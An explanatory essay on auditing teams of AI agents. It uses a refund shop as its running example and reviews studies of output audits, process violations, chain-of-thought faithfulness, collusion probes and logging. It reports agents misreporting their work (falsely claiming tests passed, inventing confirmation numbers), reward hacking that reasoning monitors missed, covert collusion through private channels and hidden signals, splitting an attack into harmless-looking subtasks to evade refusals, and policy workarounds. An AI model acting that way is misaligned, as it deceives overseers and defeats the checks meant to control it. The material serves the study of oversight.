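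Diffusion of responsibility explains some of the transcripts poorly. In these, some consultancy agents objected instead of leaving the problem to others, and the other agents worked around them, first ignoring their emails and then dropping them from the correspondence.

Narrow instructions are a more likely cause in many cases. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected finances did not. If a manager leaves a constraint out of a subtask, the agent assigned to it may never learn of the constraint.

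Information can also get lost between agents. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the aim was to limit misinformation, but another agent's code ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Shen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the division of work. The ranking looks at least as likely to be a mistake as a decision to put views before truth. The coders shared a codebase, so any of them could have noticed the problem.

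An experiment by Anthropic shows that a group of agents can choose much less accurately than a single agent, even without any ethical conflict. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. With most models, the group chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases.

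It may also matter that none of the consultancy roles Shen and colleagues describe includes a duty to raise ethical problems or the power to stop a proposal. Agents that noticed a problem often added a caveat to a colleague's suggestion instead of rejecting it, so the final proposal contained both. The coders could reject each other's work but tended to run the existing tests and approve it. One approved a plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues mention in their introduction that simple forms of review did not close the gap, but they give no results for those experiments.

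Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same narrow subtask twice, once as part of a team and once with no mention of colleagues. If it ignored the ethical problem both times, diffusion of responsibility could not be the reason. They could also give one agent a veto and a duty to object, and see whether the gap closed.

### What a certificate for one agent is worth

Suppose a company tested Opus 4.1 alone on the bank's request, saw it refuse and certified it as safe. In the consultancy, an agent searching the web for market data would never have to decide whether to refuse that request, so the certificate would be accurate but of little use for predicting how the team would behave.

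People can exploit this. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a hacking group that had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other Claude agents. Testing whether an agent refuses each subtask would reveal little, because each looks acceptable. Anderson sees a related problem in the OpenAI agents that organised themselves to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Yet the reports AI companies publish about new models contain almost no tests of several agents together.

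Individual tests can still rule out unsuitable agents. GPT-4.1's low ethics scores when working alone correctly pointed to problems in its teams, and better training of the individual model removed most of the gap in two of the three settings in the table. But the news task shows that a company cannot count on this. A certificate for a team would need to specify the models, prompts, tools and lines of communication tested. If the results from the 90 consultancies hold more widely, a new model or prompt would be a stronger reason to retest than a new reporting line.

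The shop can do this kind of testing because it controls all six agents. Testing becomes much harder if the paying agent belongs to a bank. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that when different organisations' agents interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The shop could test its own five agents with a simulated bank, but the bank could change the real agent's model or prompt the next day.

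## Can an audit rely on outputs alone?

The shop could hire an auditor for its refund team and hand over nothing but the list of payments. It could also open up more of the system, level by level:

| Level | In the refund team |
|---|---|
| Outputs | payments, and whatever the team writes to customers |
| Messages and actions | what the agents send each other, which tools they call and what the tools return |
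| Declared commitments | the roles, duties and promises that the messages and actions should have satisfied |
| Private reasoning | the text a model writes for itself before it acts |
| Internal activations | the numbers inside the model's neural network while it computes |

An output audit uses only the outputs, whereas a commitment audit also needs the messages, actions and commitments. Zhang and colleagues argue that a record of interactions is ambiguous unless the auditor knows what work was owed, and that an auditor can't check a list of obligations without evidence of what happened.

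An auditor's level of access depends partly on who the auditor is. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes three typical cases. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates. A company that uses someone else's model also has the logs, prompts, tool calls and orchestration settings. Only the model's owner has its weights and training data. The shop could therefore support a commitment audit of its own team without asking the model's maker for anything.

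Whether an audit can rely on outputs alone depends on its purpose, how rare the harm is, and whether the agents follow the structure they were given.

### The case for outputs

The shop lost 900 dollars because of a wrong payment. A checker that stays silent costs the shop nothing if every payment is right, and customers don't care how the agents divided up the work.

Checking the result can also be more accurate than reading the record. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary software, compared two automatic graders with human judges on 120 tasks. A program that inspected the software's final state agreed with the humans on 113 tasks. A language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions and looked at selected screenshots agreed on 95. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that records may leave out the final state, so the grader can judge only what the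 agent recorded. Records may also include false reports from the agent. Reviews in *AgentLens* (2026) describe coding agents that claimed all checks had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing.

An approved action can have an effect that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) used 38 pairs of cases in which everything visible before execution was identical, but one action in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A check based only on what was visible before execution must treat both cases in a pair alike, so if it allows x of the harmless actions, it can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. In the shop, the payment software could pay twice even if the payment was correctly approved.

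Output audits also work on components that the auditor cannot open, such as a bank's payment agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists this as an advantage of black-box access, which means access only to a system's inputs and outputs. The paper also notes that auditors can try new inputs instead of waiting for incidents, and that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This last advantage disappears if the system can tell an auditor from a customer.

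Some violations are easier to see in the outputs than in any one agent's conduct. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulate a company whose service agents may each give a customer credit up to an individual limit. Every agent can stay within its limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. An auditor who checked each agent against its own limit would find nothing wrong, but the payment ledger would immediately show the excess. A commitment audit would catch it only if someone had a duty to monitor the total.

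Finally, a structure that suits auditors may not suit the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of coordinating teams of 4 to 256 agents on 25,000 tasks. The best method fixed the order in which agents took their turns but let them choose their own roles, and it outperformed centralised coordination by 14%. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, so an auditor would have struggled to find a permanent "checker". However, weaker models did better with a rigid structure, and *OrgAgent* (2026) found that a company-style hierarchy generally outperformed both flat teams and single agents. Fixed roles may therefore make a capable team perform worse, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do. A commitment audit also doesn't strictly require fixed roles, since an agent that chooses its own role can announce the choice and have it logged.

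### What a correct result can hide

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute for a bank customer. The bank requires written confirmation, and US rules oblige it to tell the customer this and give an address. Only one agent does so, but the bank's records of the two disputes are identical.

The researchers ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields and graded the result and the process separately. Of the 840 runs, 69% achieved the right result, but only 14% did so while following the required process. About four out of five correct results therefore involved a breach of procedure.

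Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem in retail and airline tasks, which include refunds. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a hidden violation, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%, but when only successes without violations counted, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. Some of the violations would seriously affect customers. Mistral Large 3 made up prices and confirmation numbers, and GPT-5 sometimes promised actions it never carried out.

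These percentages overstate the case against output audits. Both studies count any violation, however trivial, as a failure. They also compare the process with a very limited output audit, which checks only the final state of a database. Messages to the customer are output too, and an auditor who also read them would catch many of these violations, such as a missing notice or an invented confirmation number. The agents also worked alone, so the results provide no evidence about handovers between agents.

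*AgentLeak* tests whether teams of agents leak private data. In one healthcare case, a scheduling agent sent the patient a faultless appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of team runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents, so an output audit would have rated the teams as safer. When messages between agents and shared memory were also counted, 68.9% of team runs leaked. An output audit would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the team runs that leaked. Not everyone would call all of these leaks harmful, because the benchmark applies a strict standard under which an agent should not receive data it doesn't need, even from another agent in the same system.

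An omission, such as the checker's silence, is even harder to find in outputs if the refund happens to be correct. When something goes wrong, the shop may not be able to tell from the output what to repair. After the 900-dollar payment, it might replace both eligibility agents and leave the paying agent still treating silence as approval. Ma and colleagues make the same point about their compensation cap, because a total that is too high does not show which interaction allowed it. Their system gives an auditing agent the workflow record and asks it to cite the steps that led to the violation. Another agent then changes the workflow, a third reviews the change, and the simulation runs again to check whether the problem is gone.

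### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose the shop runs n test refunds and finds no wrong payment. If each test independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n`

After 300 clean tests, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds go wrong. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean tests. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 300 tests would all come back clean 97% of the time.

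Checking whether each agent did its duty can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the checker fails to reply to one in 50 large refunds, and one in 200 large refunds should be refused. Suppose also that the two are unrelated, that the paying agent treats silence as approval, and that the checker makes no mistakes when it does reply. One in 10,000 large refunds (50 × 200) is then paid wrongly. An auditor who sees only payments needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. An auditor who searches the log for missing verdicts needs only about 150 large refunds for the same chance of finding one.

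The second auditor needs so many fewer cases only because the harm is much rarer than the breach that causes it. If every silence led to a wrong payment, both auditors would need 150 cases. The second auditor must also know what to look for, since a search for missing verdicts would not uncover the false purchase date in the database.

The 3/n bound applies only to independent trials, and a hundred variations on one refund request are not independent. The count must restart whenever the model or prompt changes. The tests must also resemble real requests, including those from people trying to cheat. More generally, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

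Once the team is at work, the shop can check every payment instead of a sample. But to recognise a wrong payment, it needs a source of correct information other than the database that gave the agents wrong information. These checks also happen only after the money has been paid.

### Checking promises without reading minds

An auditor can inspect an agent more deeply without finding out what it believed or intended. Munindar Singh made this argument in 1998, when researchers wanted agents from different makers to communicate in shared languages. The leading languages relied on ideas such as belief and intention. In one of them, an agent could tell another that it was raining only if the speaker believed this and could establish that the listener did not.

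Singh asked how anyone could check such a rule. An auditor might search the program for a data structure labelled "beliefs" that contains the word "raining". But most agents have no such structure, and two agents with identical ones can behave differently because the rest of their code differs. If the auditor doesn't insist on an explicit structure, anyone can attribute any belief to any agent. Compliance would then depend on the documentation, and a designer could satisfy the standard by adding a comment that the program is correct.

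Singh argued that a standard is useless if nobody can establish who broke it, so he proposed defining roles by public commitments. A selling agent might have to answer requests for prices, quote the same price to everyone within a set period, and honour a quote if the buyer accepts in time. An auditor can check these duties from the messages alone, so the agent's maker can keep its code secret. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, likewise treat auditability as possible even when nobody can explain a system's inner workings.

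Singh's argument supports the view that an auditor needs to see the agent's messages and duties as well as its outputs, but not its mind. A list of completed sales would not show that the seller had quoted two buyers different prices, because one of them may have left without buying.

*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) sets out where nine researchers, including Singh, agreed and disagreed. All nine accepted that communication between independently built agents needs a public, social basis. The standards body FIPA had instead kept a standard based on intentions, after inviting alternatives. In practice, the agent platform JADE offered FIPA's message types without implementing their official meaning.

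Frank Dignum, one of the nine, objected that commitments were "just shifting the problem", since anyone can establish that an agent has a commitment without learning what the agent will do. Amit Chopra replied that commitments only supply the expectation by which to judge an agent, and that its internal design determines whether it meets that expectation. This is a good answer for an auditor investigating something the team has already done, such as last night's refund, but it is less help to an auditor who has to say whether the team will be safe in future.

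Jamal Bentahar still used beliefs and intentions to explain how agents decide what to communicate. He also pointed out that an agent can fulfil its commitments by unauthorised means, or break rules it never committed to. For example, the checker could deliver every verdict on time by reading customers' private email, which the shop can forbid only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis also opposed FIPA's approach, but they doubted that commitment could explain every kind of message. They argued that an agent's report ought to be true in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, which is an expectation about how things normally go rather than a personal obligation. On this view, the eligibility agents' false reports were unreliable but did not in themselves break a promise.

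Public records also don't show why an agent breached a commitment. A checker that crashed and one that deliberately kept quiet would have breached the same commitment, but the shop would want to respond differently to each. Models now write out reasoning and researchers can examine their activations, which gives auditors possible evidence that Singh's argument did not cover. But agents' own accounts may be unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about their responsibility had little connection with how they had behaved.

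### From black-box access to deeper access

A similar dispute arose over audits of individual AI models. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. When they wrote, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access.

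Casper and colleagues had several objections to black-box audits besides the limits of finite testing. Black-box auditors cannot study components separately, so they cannot tell whether a model refused a harmful request or a filter in front of it did. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place. When auditors find a problem, they learn little about how to fix it. Casper and colleagues therefore recommended white-box access, which includes access to the model's weights and activations and the ability to train it further. They also recommended "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and details of how the system is used.

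Most of this concerns the inside of a model, whereas a commitment audit examines what happens between agents. The term "grey-box" can obscure this difference. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a system's inner workings, such as some of its activations, while *AI Forensics* uses it for access to logs, prompts and tool calls but not to the model's internals. An auditor who advertises a "grey-box audit" should explain which kind of access it involves.

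Later proposals give auditors deeper access when an audit must provide more confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), limited assurance takes a few weeks and relies on API access to the models, plus a little internal information. Moderate assurance takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. High assurance takes years and requires white-box access and the authority to examine any area of concern. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and recommends grey-box access when a model's abilities have increased sharply.

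Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training neural networks as auditors and varying how much of a model each auditor could access, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large the auditor was.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

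In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score improved auditors' performance by an average of 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one closest to the input added 0.05.

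The classifiers in these two tasks were tiny, with five input values each, so the numbers will not carry over to a refund team, but what an audit needs will probably still depend on its purpose. More outputs would help the shop find out whether it refuses one group of customers more often than another, but a longer list of payments won't show whether the checker really reviewed the cases it approved.

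### When the declared structure is fiction

A commitment audit assumes that agents' declared roles are related to their behavior, which may be false. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes a language-model agent's role prompt as a statement of functions and duties with "nothing to make them bind". *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) explains how a constraint can be lost as agents store it and pass it on. For example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder can turn into "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect a configuration can widen into permission to edit it.

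The record can be wrong even when the agents behave correctly. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counted 36 problems with roles. In 30 of them, the software failed to assign or evaluate roles properly. In the other six, it stored the wrong role in the log or chat history although execution was correct. One user of AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, found that messages from the agent representing the user appeared under the assistant's role. An auditor relying on such a record could easily blame the wrong party. A commitment audit also needs records of approvals and handovers between agents, but according to Nian and colleagues, logs often omit these events or represent them poorly.

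A commitment audit is meant to find rule violations, but they become a problem for the audit when agents commit them constantly and nothing bad happens. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 151 of the 164 runs that passed every check of the final state violated a check of the process. If 92% of successful runs contain a violation, finding one in a failed run explains very little. According to the study, the severity of each deviation depends on the field.

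To find out whether a duty matters, the shop can compare how often payments are wrong with and without a breach of that duty, though this takes a great many cases if wrong payments are rare. A quicker way is to switch off the checker during a test and request a refund of 900 dollars. If the money goes out anyway, the approval rule was not controlling the payment, even if it appears in the role descriptions.

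## What do agents' explanations, reasoning and internal states add?

The shop's log shows that the checker never gave a verdict on the 900-dollar refund, but it doesn't show why. The head of customer service could ask the checker for an explanation, or read the reasoning it wrote for itself that night. Someone with access to the model's internals could also examine its activations. How much any of this would help depends on how often such evidence matches what caused the behaviour.

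### Asking an agent to explain itself

Cranefield and Oren propose that agents should be able to account for their conduct and demand the same of other agents. They argue that norms and commitments matter but are only part of accountability. An agent that may have to answer for a task must decide beforehand what to record. If the task goes badly, another agent must decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile, what to ask, whether to accept the answers and which remedy to choose.

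In one of their examples, a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives 31 minutes late could demand an explanation, but this may be worth the trouble only if the delay made them miss an expensive flight. Knowing that the driver was late is therefore not enough to decide whether to demand one.

They also want more than Baldoni and colleagues' accountability agreements, which suit agents that share a view of the task and can account for it with a single list of events. Agents from different organisations may have different knowledge, plans and norms, so they may have to argue about what happened.

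Their earthquake example shows what such questioning could achieve. The operator first asked the delivery robot why it had not taken a direct route. It answered that a rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot explained that it had been carrying out a high-priority rescue. The operator accepted this but kept asking, and discovered the rule that had stopped the delivery robot from requesting a fresh map. The robot had followed the rule correctly, but the rule was bad, so an audit that looked only for broken rules could have missed the problem.

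Besides changing the rule, the operator told the mapping drones to fly more often for a week and postpone their maintenance checks. A few days later, several drones broke down because they had missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor held another inquiry, found that the operator had not consulted a technician, and made doing so compulsory. Cranefield and Oren warn that remedies like this can accumulate and create bureaucracy.

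The example is invented, and its robots always answer truthfully. Explanations from language models are less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them by planting a reason in a model's reasoning. They chose 50 questions that ask for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and for which three open models almost always included a particular item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that gave a reason to leave this item out. Some reasons were plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) and some extreme (hatred of humans). The item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the type of reason.

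The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The table shows how often each model gave the planted reason.

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models often invented another reason, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. The percentages are lower bounds, because an answer counted only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The researchers also seem to have asked the question about every list, including those that still contained the item, which would lower the rates further. Even so, if a model gives the true reason 1% of the time when that reason is embarrassing, its explanations are poor evidence of why it acted.

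In a smaller case study, the researchers put the instruction in the user's prompt instead, and the model explained that the user had asked for the omission. An auditor can check that kind of explanation. For example, if the checker says that the refund case arrived without an amount, the auditor can verify this in the message log. But there may be nothing to check the explanation against if the checker says that the case seemed too risky to approve.

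### Reading what the agent wrote at the time

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, changing this text changed the lists, which shows that it can affect what the model does. But the text may leave out other influences. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

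*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the reasoning of 12 open-weight models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

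Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of their own supposed earlier answers. This makes it harder to audit a team of agents, because they constantly read their colleagues' opinions and their own past conclusions. If one eligibility agent simply followed the other's verdict, its reasoning might well not show this.

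The reasoning was still much more informative than the answers. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. An auditor who has the reasoning can therefore learn things that an agent's messages leave out.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. An earlier study found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young found 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter. Young also attributed every switch to the hint, although a model would sometimes have changed an uncertain answer anyway.

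Researchers also disagree about whether failing to mention a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it does not necessarily do so, and that a mention can also mislead, because a model may mention a hint only when comparing it with an answer it has already reached. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up during the reasoning, in which case there may be no single sentence where the model could have admitted the influence. To test this, the study has the model redo the rest of its reasoning from different points and compares the answers.

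Training can also unintentionally make reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training shapes the chain of thought to help produce high-reward outputs, which it can do without containing the information an auditor needs. Training for shorter reasoning can remove that information too.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks in which the reward conflicted with the instructions. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two equally good responses, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, a program earned a reward only if it passed some of its tests and failed others. Control models received rewards that matched the instructions.

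The models learned to do what the reward favoured in at least 93% of cases on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the programming task, but they mostly still discussed the instructions in their reasoning. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the violations on average. Some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning was about staying within the limit. An output audit would have caught those by counting words. Similarly, a checker rewarded for approvals in training might reason carefully about the refund policy and then approve the refund regardless.

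Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy. They had a language model examine samples from the training and describe what the reward really favoured, then included that description in the prompts during training. The models' reasoning became more open about their actual aim, and the monitor's score rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that training a model to produce informative reasoning restores much of what a monitor needs. An auditor who plans to rely on an agent's reasoning should therefore find out how its maker trained it.

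### Probing several agents together

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers record activations from examples they have already labelled, such as messages from colluding and honest agents, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then gives each new message a score:

`s = w · h`

Here h is the list of activations and w is the direction. A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles those in the colluding examples, but it doesn't show what the agent is thinking.

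Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied probes to whole groups. In their main setting, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half of the runs, two of them have a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards a worse option without revealing that they are working together. The researchers score each agent and combine the scores. One method takes the highest score. Another sorts the scores from highest to lowest and compares the top two with the rest:

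`(s1 + s2)/2 − (s3 + s4)/2`

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees in subject areas they had not seen in training. On a blackjack task in which agents hid signals in ordinary table talk, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. Language models reading the transcripts on the same task could not detect the collusion unless they first saw examples.

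The results were weaker in less familiar situations, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. When the alarm was set so that only 1% of honest runs would trigger it, the best method caught 38% of the collusion.

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault cut their messages short, so neither could do so properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. The probes' AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.73, and the agents put any coordination into words in only two of those rounds. The researchers leave open whether the agents were colluding or just showing poor judgment. Someone auditing the agents' commitments would not need to decide, because in either case a reviewer breaches its duty by approving work it cannot check.

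Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, identified a more basic problem with earlier tests, in which every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed just by detecting the instruction. To check for this, they added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built in the way Rose and colleagues describe could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input, which showed that it had mostly been relying on the prompt.

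To study the decision to collude more directly, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 even without the instruction. When they allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, then in 100,000 runs that probe would catch 45 of the 100 cases and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

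Reading the public discussion rarely exposed collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the intended outcome in public before the vote, and the best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught only 5% of attempts. But that detector could not see the private channel or the prompts. An organization that logs all its agents' prompts and messages could read the instruction to collude.

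Probes are more useful when there is no instruction to find, such as when an agent acquired a harmful goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents, and the probe that had mostly responded to prompts separated them from similarly trained honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995. However, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs at the alarm threshold set on the earlier data. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the trained-in goal.

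Probes also need labelled examples, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out that these exist only for tactics someone anticipated. The paper instead compares agents' internal states, looking for pairs that share something the others lack. Without labels, this method reached an AUROC of 0.921 on familiar kinds of scenario, compared with 0.993 for trained probes. In new scenarios where agents had distinct roles, it fell to 0.519, compared with 0.729 for the probes. The method assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, which they are not in a team where one agent checks work and another makes payments.

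All these methods require access to the internals of every agent they examine. A shop that rents closed models over the internet cannot use these methods, and neither can its auditor unless the model's maker cooperates.

### Can auditors now verify mental states?

Singh argued in 1998 that standards for agents should not depend on beliefs and intentions because nobody could check them. This is arguably less true now. Agents produce text that influences their actions and often includes things they conceal in their messages, and investigators of the attack on Hugging Face used the agents' reasoning transcripts. Activations can also provide evidence. When Mohsin and Rahman erased their probe's direction from colluders' internal states, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. The direction therefore played some part in the behaviour, unlike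 a comment that a designer adds to a program to satisfy a standard.

The case against relying on this evidence is that it does not meet Singh's requirement that outsiders be able to establish who broke the standard. They cannot do so with two classifiers that differ by 13 percentage points on the same reasoning, or with a probe that confuses receiving an instruction with following it. Outsiders may also have no reasoning to read, because the makers of many closed models do not publish it in full. Even if they can read it, an agent may have had a bad motive that its reasoning does not show.

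Singh's advice therefore still seems right for writing duties. The shop should require a verdict within ten minutes, not a sincere intention to give one. The checker's reasoning is more useful after a breach, when the shop has to decide what to repair. If the checker wrote that it would skip large refunds because the queue was too long, the shop can change the checker's instructions. If the text breaks off mid-sentence, a crash is more likely. If the reasoning looks normal, the auditor learns little about the cause, but the checker is still in breach because the verdict is missing.

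## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

If the checker gave no verdict on the 900-dollar refund, it breached its duty. The main evidence that it gave none is a log with no verdict in it. But the log would look the same if the checker had replied in time and the software had failed to save the message, and the auditor would then wrongly blame the checker.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain to support a verdict. They write the result of an audit as

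`V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)`

Here s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The symbol ν stands for "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r for the responsible component or chain of components, and σ for whatever protects the record from later changes. Each part has a matching condition:

| Part | Condition | What the refund team would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| s | Recoverable actions | the payment, with its amount, recipient and time |
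| c | Coverage of the whole execution | the handover to the checker, the wait for a verdict, any retries |
| ν | Checkable policy | every fact the approval rule depends on, including who approved |
| r | Attributable responsibility | who gave the paying agent its task, back to the person who set the team to work |
| σ | Intact evidence | something that would reveal a later edit |

A log can meet one condition and fail another. If an entry records a payment but not the amount, the log covers the action but the auditor can't reconstruct it. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email in the log can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

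Nian and colleagues consider all five conditions necessary, but they don't prove that the five are enough or say how complete a log has to be in practice. The other four conditions depend on intact evidence, because anyone who can secretly edit the log can fake them.

### One missing field

The paying agent treats silence as approval, so it might log the refund as "approved: yes" without naming an approver. The shop's rule requires approval from the checker. The entry would look the same whether the checker approved the refund or nobody did, so an auditor could not tell whether the payment broke the rule. Thousands more entries about database queries and customer messages would not help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the rule was followed. Before launch, the shop can go through its rules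 and make sure the log has a field for everything they mention.

This works only for rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave open how to handle a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", which requires a judgment about meaning.

Missing events are harder to detect than missing fields, because nothing in the log shows where they should have been. The software can record the start and end of each phase, so that the log shows, for example, that a wait for a verdict began at 22:03 and ended at 22:13 without one. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design pattern in which the software writes one entry before each action and another afterwards or when an error occurs. If a checker crashed halfway through its review, the log would then contain the first entry but not the second.

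*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the analysis from single actions to claims about many, such as "the checker approves every refund above 500 dollars". If the log of approvals is complete for the period, one such refund without a logged approval refutes this claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor also needs a record that would reveal a payment missing from the team's log, such as the bank statement. Suppose the log contains three large refunds, all approved. It would look the same if the team had paid a fourth without approval and left it out, so no method that relies on this log alone can confirm the claim.

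### Before, during and after the run

Nian and colleagues sort the available mechanisms into three classes. Detection inspects code and settings before deployment, and could find that the payment log has no field for the approver. Enforcement intercepts each action during execution, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and records the decision. Recovery reconstructs events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. The shop would need all three, because inspecting code can't show what the team did on a particular night, and recovery can't fill in a field that nobody recorded.

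Nian and colleagues show how large the gap is with a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them rated critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. This evidence is indirect, since an insecure project can still keep good logs. The count may also be too high, because when a later version of the scanner examined the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage classed 90% of the 680 findings as likely false alarms.

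*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

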